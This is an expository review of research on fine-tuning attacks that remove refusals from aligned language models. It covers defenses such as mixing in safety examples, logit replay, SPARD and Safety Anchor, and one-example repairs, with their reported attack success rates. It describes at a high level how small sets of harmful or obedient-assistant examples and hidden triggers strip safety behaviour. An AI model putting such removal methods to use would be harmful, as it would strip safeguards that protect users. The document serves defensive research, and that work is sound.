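In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, teaching a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests took roughly 250 to 1,500 safety examples, usually alongside at least as many benign ones. Removing refusals took 5 to 100 harmful examples. Installation therefore took between 2.5 and 300 times as many examples as removal, far below the ratio of a million examples to ten. Even this range may overstate the difference, because attackers train on harmful examples alone and stop when the model answers most requests, while the researchers who installed refusals mixed in ordinary data and often aimed for failure rates below 10%. None of these researchers trained a model on ten refusals alone, which would be the closest counterpart to Qi and colleagues' attack.

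Kim and Kim tested an even smaller intervention that involved no training. They gave pretrained models a prompt containing general instructions to be helpful and safe, two ordinary questions with answers, and three harmful questions with safe replies. When those replies gave only reasons, Llama 3.1 8B answered 6% of the requests on each harmful list and more than 80% of those on each harmless one. The effect disappears when the prompt is removed, and the written instructions probably contributed to it. Still, the result means the pretrained model could already distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones on these lists. The hundreds of safety examples in the other experiments may have done less to teach that distinction than to make the model act on it without being told.

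## Protecting an aligned model by mixing in safety examples

Safety examples mixed into a customer's data only have to preserve the model's existing refusals. The number needed varies widely. Eight harmful prompts were enough in one experiment, but in another, a thousand safety examples prevented little more than a third of the damage.

### The first mixing test

In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples released by Bianchi and colleagues into three datasets that had made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe: the 100 harmful examples, the ten examples that trained it to act as an obedient assistant, and Alpaca. They then measured the harmfulness rate again.

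The three datasets did different amounts of damage, so it helps to ask what share of the lost safety the added examples saved:

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{\text{rate without protection} - \text{rate with protection}}{\text{rate without protection} - \text{initial rate}}$$

A share of 100% means the model stayed as safe as it was before fine-tuning. The initial rates differed because each dataset came with its own system prompt: 1.8% for the harmful examples, 0% for the obedient assistant and 5.5% for Alpaca. For 100 harmful and 100 safety examples, the share is (91.8 − 23.0) / (91.8 − 1.8), or 76%. The last column below is calculated from Qi and colleagues' results and does not appear in their paper.

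| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate | Lost safety saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% | – |
| 100 harmful examples | 10 | 72.1% | 22% |
| 100 harmful examples | 50 | 26.4% | 73% |
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% | 76% |
| 10 obedient-assistant examples | 0 | 87.3% | – |
| 10 obedient-assistant examples | 3 | 43.3% | 50% |
| 10 obedient-assistant examples | 5 | 40.0% | 54% |
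| 10 obedient-assistant examples | 10 | 13.0% | 85% |
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% | – |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% | 38% |
| Alpaca | 500 | 19.7% | 46% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% | 37% |

One safety example for each harmful one prevented about three quarters of the safety loss, and the same ratio did slightly better against the obedient-assistant data. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so even 1,000 safety examples made up about 2% of the mixture. The Alpaca rates with 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples correspond to 72, 65 and 73 fully harmful replies out of 330. Differences that small could be due to chance, so the table does not show that 1,000 safety examples work worse than 500, but it does suggest that going from 250 to 1,000 helped very little.

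The model did not return to its initial rate in any of the three cases. Qi and colleagues expected this because OpenAI had aligned the original model with RLHF, while the added examples only trained it to imitate refusals.

Another reason, when the data includes harmful examples, is that they remain part of the loss that training minimizes. Suppose the model could not tell the requests in the *h* harmful examples from those in the *s* safety examples. Training would then push its probability of refusing toward *s*/(*s* + *h*). With 100 harmful examples, that is 9% for 10 safety examples, 33% for 50 and 50% for 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, avoiding a fully harmful reply to 28%, 74% and 77% of the test instructions. The comparison is rough, since a reply can fall short of fully harmful without being a refusal, but it suggests that OpenAI's earlier refusal training still had some effect. Adding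 more safety examples only outweighs the harmful ones, which keep pushing the model to comply throughout training.

That argument doesn't apply to Alpaca, because very little of its data contradicts the safety examples. The safety examples may have been too rare in the mixture, or may have covered too few of the 11 kinds of harm in the test. Qi and colleagues did not determine which.

### Plain mixing in newer experiments

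Later studies mostly add safety examples as a fixed percentage of the customer's data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used 5%. It treated the loss of refusals as a problem of *continual learning*, the study of how to train a network on a new task without erasing what it learned on an old one (in this case, refusing).

The team first aligned a pretrained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers to harmless requests that sounded harmful. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, after replacing a tenth of the data with harmful examples. The attack success rate was 76.7% without safety examples and 5.8% with 250 of them mixed in. Mixing worked about as well when the fine-tuning task was rating film reviews (78.3% without safety examples, 6.4% with them) or writing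 code (86.9% without, 7.2% with).

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, got a very different result with nearly the same method. They fine-tuned a finished model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K plus harmful examples equal to a tenth of the task data. They repeated this with harmful examples from four sources, and the average attack success rate rose from 19.0% to 87.9%. With 3% safety examples, chosen at random, mixed in, the rate still rose to 73.6%, so mixing prevented only 21% of the increase. When the task was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, mixing did not help. The rate was 40.3% without safety examples and 41.7% with them.

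The difference between 3% and 5% can hardly explain a gap this large. Chen and colleagues trained on GSM8K for ten epochs, so they repeated the harmful examples more times than Alssum and colleagues, who trained for three. Chen and colleagues also counted moderately harmful replies as successful attacks.

The origin of the safety examples may also matter. Alssum and colleagues took theirs from the data used to align the model, so the model was rehearsing something it had recently learned. Chen and colleagues took theirs from public collections that Qwen's developers may never have used. Neither team directly tested whether rehearsal explains part of the difference. If it does, a developer that fine-tunes its own models has an advantage over an outside customer, because it still has the original safety data.

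### Safety data that makes a model less safe

Adding data labeled as safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with no harmful examples added deliberately. They added 1% safety data to each task, about 70 to 100 examples drawn at random from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the average attack success rate over the seven tasks.

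| Model | No safety data | 1% from BeaverTails | 1% from Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

The two columns differ only in the source of the examples; the number of examples, their share of the data and the training method were the same. For Llama, examples from one source removed most of the danger, while those from BeaverTails nearly tripled it. Raising the share of BeaverTails data made the models even less safe.

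Zhang, Zhou and colleagues blame noisy examples, and some of that noise may be long replies that aren't refusals. When they picked the Aegis examples with the longest replies, Llama's attack success rate was 53.7%, compared with 7.5% for randomly chosen Aegis examples. Refusals are usually short, so the long replies probably discussed the harmful requests. If so, some of these "safety" examples taught the model to engage with such requests, much as harmful examples do. Selecting only actual refusals from BeaverTails, spread evenly across kinds of harm, brought Llama's rate down to 27.9%, which was still higher than with no safety data.

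Some safety examples also protect a model more than others. The researchers gave each model harmful prompts from Aegis, sorted them by whether the model already refused, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. For all three models, training on the prompts the model had answered protected it better than training on those it had refused.

Their selection method, DataRx, turns this into a score. It runs 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers through the model and averages the internal activity for each group at every layer. It then scores any prompt and reply by whether the model's activity lies closer to the refusals or to the harmful answers. Each candidate safety example gets two scores, one with the safe reply from the dataset and one with the model's own reply. The method keeps the examples with the largest difference, where the model has most to learn. With 1% of data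 selected this way, Llama's attack success rate was 13.7% using BeaverTails and 4.3% using Aegis.

In tests on GSM8K with varying amounts of safety data, the mixtures that made the models safer still generally produced more wrongful refusals, even with better examples. Adding more Aegis data didn't always help, and sometimes the attack success rate rose again. The researchers suggest that a narrow set of examples leads the model to learn a few patterns of risk too closely.

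### Safety examples during training or before it

Plain mixing handles safety examples like the rest of the training data. A provider that runs the training has other options, such as choosing when to use the safety examples.

In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training Llama 3 8B. In one, they aligned the pretrained model on safety data and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 user examples from GSM8K, some of them harmful. In the other, they trained the pretrained model on both kinds of data at once. They measured a *harmful score*, the percentage of replies to harmful test prompts that a classifier rates as harmful.

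| Use of the safety data | 10% of user data harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples before the user data | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 10,000 examples before the user data | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 examples alongside the user data | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

A thousand safety examples used alongside the user data protected the model better than ten thousand used beforehand. A developer's original safety data is also used only before any attack, so its size is a poor guide to how many examples would be enough during the training that follows.

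The combined run was also more accurate at mathematics, scoring 47.9% compared with 43.4% for the model aligned beforehand on 1,000 examples. But its two goals conflicted more often. The gradients from the safety data and the user data pointed in opposing directions in 37% of comparisons, compared with about 4% in the two-stage runs. Ham and colleagues' own method reduces this conflict by using a separate aligned model to filter harmful prompts out of the user data and supply the replies that the new model should learn to match.

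The comparison shows how much timing matters when a small safety dataset is the model's only source of refusals. It isn't a pure test of protection, because the combined run started from a model with no refusals to protect.

### Copying the original model's outputs

An aligned model contains more information about how to refuse than a few hundred written refusals do. *Dark experience replay*, a method from continual learning that Alssum and colleagues adapted, makes use of this. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the aligned model on a set of safety examples and stores its *logits*, the scores it gives to every possible next word or word fragment. During fine-tuning, the provider keeps showing these examples to the model and penalizes any change in its scores:

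$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on user data} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the stored set of scores for a safety example *x*, *f* is the current output of the model being fine-tuned, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A written refusal provides only the words to use, while the stored scores also show how likely all the alternatives were under the aligned model.

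On GSM8K with 500 harmful examples in the data, this method held the attack success rate to 2.3% with 250 safety examples, compared with 5.8% for plain mixing. With 50 safety examples, the rate was 3.5%. The unprotected model's rate was 76.7%, so those 50 examples prevented at least 95% of the rise in attack success, although the harmful examples outnumbered them ten to one. With 250 safety examples and the harmful share tripled to 30%, the rate was 4.8%.

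Another method they tested uses no safety examples. It penalizes any drift between the model's internal activity on the user's data and the aligned model's. The attack success rate was 2.7% when 10% of the data was harmful, but 55.6% when 20% was. Once the harmful share grows, safety examples seem to add protection that staying close to the aligned model doesn't provide.

### Correcting each step

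Chen and colleagues' method, SPARD, uses safety examples as a limit that training may not cross. It starts each round with an ordinary gradient step on the user's data, which moves the weights from θ to θ⁺. It then measures the loss on a safety example, meaning how improbable the model now finds the safe reply. If the loss is below a threshold τ, the step stands. If it is above, the method takes the gradient *g* of the safety loss and moves the weights back along it:

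$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^{+} - \min\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^{+}) - \tau}{\lVert g \rVert^2},\ \eta\right) g$$

The fraction is the smallest correction that would bring the loss back to the threshold if the loss changed linearly, and η caps the correction. Removing the cap made the model safer but lowered its accuracy in mathematics by almost four percentage points.

With the same 3% of safety examples, again chosen at random, the Qwen model's average attack success rate was 15.9% under this procedure, compared with 73.6% under plain mixing. SPARD's selection method lowered the rate further, to 9.5%. It picks examples that resemble the fine-tuning data but differ from one another, because near-duplicates cover only a narrow range of harm.

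Part of the gain from careful selection may not carry over to real attacks. The safety examples were chosen to resemble the fine-tuning data, which included the harmful examples, and the safety examples, harmful examples and test prompts all came from the same public collections. A provider facing an unknown attacker might not have such closely matched safety data. The shared sources may also explain how a model with an initial rate of 19.0% could end up safer than it began.

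Chen and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples. The attack success rate was lowest at 3 to 5% and rose slightly at higher shares. They recommend a range printed as "[0.03, 0, 1]", which presumably means 3 to 10%.

A threshold on the average safety loss can hide serious failures. If fine-tuning leaves 95 of 100 safety examples untouched and ruins the other five, the average may still look acceptable. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit how many examples may get worse:

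$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Δℓ is the increase in loss on one safety example since fine-tuning began, and the sum counts the examples on which it exceeds τ. Entesari and Fazlyab set α to 0.05 in their main experiments, so the loss could rise by more than τ on at most 5% of the safety examples. Because a count has no useful gradient, the method replaces it with a continuous upper bound. It then changes each training step only as much as needed to stay within the limit. The researchers used 5,000 safety examples against 1,000 user examples, half of them harmful, and report better results than earlier defenses on three tasks and three models, including two from the Qwen 3.5 series. They aimed for reliability under heavy attack and did not try to keep the safety dataset small.

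### Reducing the weight of harmful examples

A provider can also use safety examples to reduce the influence of harmful ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, give every user example a weight that determines how much it influences training. The weights start out equal.

Each round has two steps. The method first updates the model on a batch of safety examples and a batch of user examples, multiplying the loss on each user example by its weight. Then it adjusts the weights, roughly according to this rule:

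$$\Delta w_i \propto -\sigma_i\left(\ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k\right)$$

In this formula, ℓ is the loss on a user example and σ is that example's current share of the total weight. An example's weight falls if its loss is above the weighted average and rises if its loss is below it. Because the model is learning to refuse at the same time, it assigns low probability to the replies in harmful examples, so their loss is high and their weight falls. They then affect the next update less, and their loss stays high. No one has to label any of the user's data as harmful.

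Hu and colleagues ran a test on film reviews in which 30% of the 1,000 user examples were harmful. Without safety data, the harmful score was 78.1. Mixing in 1,000 safety examples without weights reduced it to 11.2, and adding weights reduced it to 1.2. Most of the protection therefore came from the safety examples themselves. Accuracy on the film reviews barely changed.

With 10% harmful data, the score stayed below 2 even when the researchers cut the safety set to 100 examples. But as in Ham and colleagues' combined run, the model learned from the safety and user data together, with no separate alignment stage beforehand. These numbers therefore reflect how well the safety examples instilled safe behavior as well as how well they protected it.

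### Eight prompts as an anchor

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest set of safety data. The researchers argue that many defenses fail because a model has so many weights that, if a defense blocks one way of changing them, training still produces the same harmful answers by changing them in another way. In one test, they trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to those of the aligned model. The harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance between the two sets of weights hardly changed.

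Lu and colleagues therefore constrain the last point before the model produces a word. At each position in a text, the model's final layer yields a list of numbers, the *final hidden state*, from which it calculates the score of every possible next word. Before fine-tuning, the method runs the aligned model on eight harmful prompts and stores the hidden state at the end of each. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

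$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on user data} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k) \rVert^2$$

The prompts have no written replies, so each safety example pairs a prompt with the aligned model's own stored response.

The researchers fine-tuned an aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews, for 20 epochs.

| Harmful share of user data | Harmful score without protection | With eight prompts |
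|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.9 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 67.8 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 74.3 | 7.3 |

With protection, the score averaged about 6 as the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 300. A single randomly chosen prompt worked almost as well, with a score of about 6 when 10% of the examples were harmful. Applying the same penalty at earlier layers left the score above 50, which fits the argument that later layers can undo a constraint on earlier ones.

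One harmful prompt can stand in for many because the aligned model represents harmful requests in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that the average distance from a stored prompt's hidden state was about 2.5 for new harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless ones, so keeping the hidden state of one harmful prompt stable tends to stabilize those of other harmful requests too. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one might also lie close enough to be affected, and the model might wrongly refuse it. The main tests of usefulness were unlikely to reveal such refusals because they covered film reviews, news topics, mathematics and general instructions.

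### Number, share or method

Once a method works well, the number of safety examples has little effect within the ranges researchers tried. In Alssum and colleagues' replay experiment, cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate by about one percentage point. Hu and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 to 100, and Lu and colleagues from eight to one, with similarly small losses in safety.

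For plain mixing, the ratio of safety to harmful examples matters within a single setup, as Qi and colleagues' first rows and Ham and colleagues' combined runs both show. It predicts very little from one setup to another:

| Plain mixing in | Safety examples per harmful example | Harmful replies without safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 0.1 | 91.8% | 72.1% |
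| Chen and colleagues | about 0.3 | 87.9% | 73.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.5 | 91.8% | 26.4% |
| Alssum and colleagues | 0.5 | 76.7% | 5.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | 1 | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 3.3 | 78.1% | 11.2% |

Small gaps in this table aren't meaningful because the models, tests and scoring rules all differ. But the same ratio of one safety example to two harmful ones left a rate of 26.4% in one study and 5.8% in another, and more than three safety examples for every harmful one left 11.2% in a third.

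On present evidence, what the safety examples contain and how training uses them matter more than how many there are. The best evidence comes from experiments that hold both the number of safety examples and their share of the training data fixed. Chen and colleagues used 3% safety examples throughout, and changing how the examples entered training lowered the attack success rate from 73.6% to 15.9%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used 1% throughout, and changing the source of the examples lowered Llama's rate from 59.2% to 7.5%.

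The number of safety examples also understates their part in training, which can use each one many times. Lu and colleagues' run on 1,000 examples, with a batch size of 32 and 20 epochs, takes about 640 gradient steps. The penalty covers all eight prompts at every step, so training uses them about 5,000 times in total. Over the same 20 epochs, it uses 100 harmful examples 2,000 times in total. SPARD similarly checks a safety example after every update on user data, however small the safety set is.

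The same defense can give very different results in different tests. Five of these teams tested Lisa, an earlier defense that alternates between user data and safety data and penalizes large changes to the weights. All five used GSM8K with about 10% harmful examples. The share of harmful replies was 1.8% in Alssum and colleagues' test, 5.1% in Hu and colleagues', 5.3% in Ham and colleagues', 19.1% in Chen and colleagues' and 40.4% in Lu and colleagues'. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models and judges used. Lu and colleagues attribute failures like this to long training, and a defense that works for three epochs may not work for twenty.

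Still, these experiments do not show that protecting refusals generally takes more data than removing them. Fifty safety examples offset most of the effect of 500 harmful ones, and eight prompts offset most of the effect of 300. The defenders had large advantages, because they controlled the training and most of them could consult an intact aligned model or the data that had aligned it. Someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals will not use that model or data.

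### What fine-tuning providers can do with this

Customers fine-tuning Amazon's Nova models can choose to mix in Amazon's own data, and Amazon recommends that this data make up 10 to 20% of the mixture for narrow tasks. That share is large enough to include the 3 to 5% of safety examples that worked best in SPARD. OpenAI's known safeguards work before and after training rather than through the data mixture.

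Screening fine-tuning data for harmful examples looks weak on its own in the published tests. Besides OpenAI's moderation tool, Qi and colleagues tried two other automatic filters on their 100 harmful instructions. One flagged four and the other flagged six. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to remove harmful examples from film-review data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on what remained gave a harmful score of 35.2, compared with 1.2 for their weighting method, and accuracy fell because the filter also removed harmless examples. Mixing in safety examples can fail too, because behavior tied to a hidden trigger can survive it.

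Compulsory mixing would also affect every customer, and the great majority don't want to remove refusals. It adds only modest computing time, which Chen and colleagues measured at about 3% for plain mixing and 8% for SPARD. Wrongful refusals are a larger problem. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues' unprotected model refused 1.3% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, largely because it answered almost everything. With replay and 250 safety examples, it refused 14.4% of them, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 22.4% to 20.8%.

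## Restoring refusals after they have been lost

One research team restored lost refusals with a single safety example, fewer than it takes to remove them. When another team repeated the procedure, refusals were fully restored in only one of twelve cases. Repairs with ten to fifty examples have also worked, but on models that had lost their refusals after training on harmless data.

### Repair with one example

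In *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models until they stopped refusing, then trained each one for ten more epochs on a single safety example. In that example, the user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and recommends following security guidelines. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. Before any of this fine-tuning, the three models' rates were 1.5%, 23.6% and 12.1%.

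| Training that removed refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| Obedient-assistant examples | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
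| 100 harmful examples plus a harmful answer to the repair question | 95.8% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 100% → 10.3% |
| Dialogue summaries, no harmful examples | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

In every row, the repaired model answered fewer harmful requests than the original aligned model had. Training on ten times as many harmful examples made almost no difference. It also didn't help an attacker to anticipate the repair and train the model to answer the question used in the safety example. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within the ten epochs.

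Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 with ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allows. The model's attack success rate fell from 96.4% to 0.0%.

Using more safety examples on the open models did little to improve safety and made the models noticeably worse at writing database queries, the task they had been fine-tuned for. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only one example.

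### How they chose the example

The candidates were 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, most of them from Anthropic's collection of adversarial conversations. The aligned Llama-2-7b-Chat wrote a refusal for each. Zhang and colleagues then searched for the example that would make this sum smallest after a repair (leaving out a term that stabilizes the search):

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{harmful}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{repaired}}\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{damaged}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{repaired}}\big)$$

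Each π stands for the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original aligned model did, and the second is small if it still performs the customer's task as the fine-tuned model did.

The search thus uses aligned models both to write the refusals and to set the standard that a good repair has to match. A provider that ran the fine-tuning itself can do this because it has an intact copy of the original model. But very little of the information from the aligned models reaches the damaged model, which is trained on only one question and a two-sentence reply. Zhang and colleagues used the same pair for all their main experiments, so they did not have to repeat the search for each model.

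Their other tests suggest that the search was not essential. They tried several examples, each on its own, to repair a Llama-2 model that had an attack success rate of 95.2%. Two other general requests, one about doing "something harmful or illegal" and one about causing damage, worked about as well as the one the search selected, reducing the rate to 0.0% and 0.3%. Requests from a specific category of harm reduced it to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

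Even the worst of these examples removed most of the damage. The test covers 11 kinds of harm, and one refusal about malware contains no information about fraud or child abuse. Either the damaged model could still recognize harmful requests, or the example made it refuse almost any request.

In one successful example, taken from an Anthropic dataset, the user asks to hear "something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question, which isn't a proper refusal. Training on this pair lowered the attack success rate to 0.0% on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, and to 19.6% on Mistral and 11.7% on Qwen, again below their initial rates. The pair contains nothing about safety, so it is very unlikely to have taught these models what is harmful.

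### Ten examples after harmless fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repaired models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, which lowered the attack success rate to 0%. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6% or 85.7% for Llama and 67.5% or 72.4% for Qwen, depending on the extra safety training.

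Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% for both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues don't report trying fewer, so the minimum may be lower in both cases. It is also unclear whether more fine-tuning requires more safety examples, because nobody tried ten on the more heavily fine-tuned models.

Safety training restored the models' refusals but not the general abilities they had lost. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four answers per question, one of the Llama models scored 66.5% before fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples and 30.6% after it, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After the safety training, it scored 32.7%. Some models got worse. The Llama and Qwen versions with the most safety training dropped by 11 and 13 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

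### Repair without safety examples

A model can regain some refusals without training. Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models begin every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and then let them continue. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the other. A fixed opening contains no information about which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models can still distinguish harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning disrupts how this ability leads to a refusal.

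Other researchers edit the weights directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds the direction associated with refusal in the original model's internal activity, then writes it into the weights of the fine-tuned model. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats part of the change made by fine-tuning as noise and removes it. It sets the strength of that edit using tests of general ability and no safety data.

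Both edits require the original model. Its weights take the place of safety examples, and they hold far more information about refusing than any small dataset could. The number of safety examples a repair needs therefore depends partly on what else the person doing it has. Someone with the original model could also go back to it, so repair is worthwhile only if it preserves what the fine-tuning taught.

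### Counting steps instead of examples

Comparing removal with restoration by the number of gradient steps is fairer than by the number of examples, but steps also differ in size. The *learning rate*, η, scales each step.

Most fine-tuning of language models uses the optimizer Adam or a close relative. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so in one step a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate. After *T* steps, the distance that a single weight θ has moved is therefore at most roughly

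$$|\theta^{(T)} - \theta^{(0)}| \lesssim T\eta$$

The table applies this to the main experiments. An incomplete final batch counts as a full step, and the repair settings that Guo and colleagues list are assumed to apply to both of their repairs.

| Training run | Steps | Learning rate | Steps × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with 10 harmful examples (Qi and colleagues, Llama 2) | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
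| Repair with 1 safety example (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Removal with 100 benign examples (Guo and colleagues) | 25 | 0.00005 | 0.00125 |
| Repair with 10 safety examples (Guo and colleagues) | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Removal with 5,000 benign examples (Guo and colleagues) | 1,250 | 0.00005 | 0.0625 |
| Repair with 50 safety examples (Guo and colleagues) | 35 | 0.00001 | 0.00035 |

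By this measure, the smallest attack by Qi and colleagues and the one-example repair are nearly the same size. The comparison is apt because the models Zhang and colleagues repaired included a Llama-2 model that ten harmful examples had damaged. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the removal is about 12 times as large as the repair after 100 examples and nearly 180 times as large after 5,000.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues name the optimizer they used for ordinary fine-tuning, and with plain gradient descent the distance would also depend on the size of the gradients. Many runs also change the learning rate during training. The product is an upper limit on the distance, because although steps on one repeated example mostly add up, steps on varied data partly cancel out.

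The large ratios in Guo and colleagues' experiments also need to be interpreted differently from the first pair. Alpaca training isn't aimed at refusals, so most of the change it made to the weights presumably served other purposes, and the loss of refusals was a side effect, whereas the repair only had to change refusals. The ratios do suggest that the repair did not return the weights to where they started, and the low MMLU scores after repair confirm this.

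None of the runs shows the minimum training needed. Qi and colleagues' five steps produced a harmfulness rate of 50%, well short of complete removal, and Zhang and colleagues trained for a fixed ten epochs. With those reservations, the comparison provides no evidence that restoring refusals takes more training than removing them.

### Does the model refuse the right things again?

Zhang and colleagues say that one example "fully" recovers safety alignment. Their evidence shows that the repaired models refuse direct harmful requests and still perform their tasks, but it does not cover refusals of harmless requests or resistance to jailbreaks.

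Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested repaired models on a benchmark of wrongful refusals such as XSTest. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a low attack success rate and still refuse ordinary requests. They trained an aligned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal. Its attack success rate on 520 harmful requests was 0%, but it also refused all 200 of the ordinary requests they tried. A second model, trained on 154 different refusals, also scored 0% and refused two thirds of the ordinary requests. Both were trained on harmless requests and for far longer than Zhang and colleagues' models, so a one-example repair might not have the same effect, but an attack success rate of 0.0% can't rule it out.

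Other results show that the repaired models did not refuse everything. The Llama model trained to write database queries on data containing 100 harmful examples scored 97.3% on that task before the repair and 97.1% after. In a milder test, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on database queries alone kept its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. Mistral and Qwen still answered between 10 and 20% of harmful requests.

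A repaired model is likely to wrongly refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one variant of the repair, Zhang and colleagues added the correction directly to the weights, scaled by a coefficient. The model recovered its safety and stayed useful only within a narrow range of coefficients, about 1.0 to 1.2. Above 1.2, it refused too many harmless requests.

The other is a reply Zhang and colleagues print as an illustration. When asked for something dangerous, the original Llama model declined and explained that the act was illegal and could hurt people. The repaired model declined in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which is nearly how its single training example ends. Kim and Kim found that training on stock refusals like this causes more wrongful refusals than training on explanations, although their models had never learned to refuse before.

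*Spectral Unforgetting* evaluated its edited models on XSTest and two tests of harmful requests, and reports no large deterioration on any of them. But it repaired models that had been trained on ordinary knowledge and reasoning data, which had not consistently made them less safe. The result is therefore weak evidence about repair after a deliberate attack.

Zhang and colleagues also did not test their repaired models against jailbreaks that use adversarial wording. They did vary the attacker's training data widely, including data that taught the model to open with a refusal and then comply, and the repair still worked. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tests its own restoration method with prefilled answers, where the attacker writes the beginning of a compliant reply and the model has to continue it. Prefilling would be a hard test for a one-example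 repair, because a model that has relearned only how to begin a refusal gets no chance to do so.

### Removing refusals a second time

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues attacked a repaired model again. If the repair left refusals weaker than they were before the first attack, a second attack might need even fewer harmful examples.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They removed and restored the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B five times in a row using ORPO, which trains a model to imitate preferred replies and avoid rejected ones. Later removals still made the model unsafe, though somewhat less so each time, and later restorations left it somewhat less safe than earlier ones had.

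That team used hundreds of examples on each side, so its results don't show how well a model repaired with one example would hold up. They do suggest that a large set of safety data doesn't guarantee a good repair. Repairs with public preference data often succeeded only partly. On Gemma 2, which had resisted most of the attacks, three of the six training methods used for repair made the model less safe. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that such data often pairs a bad reply with a merely better one, which gives the model a less definite example to learn from than a plain refusal.

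### An outside test of the one-example repair

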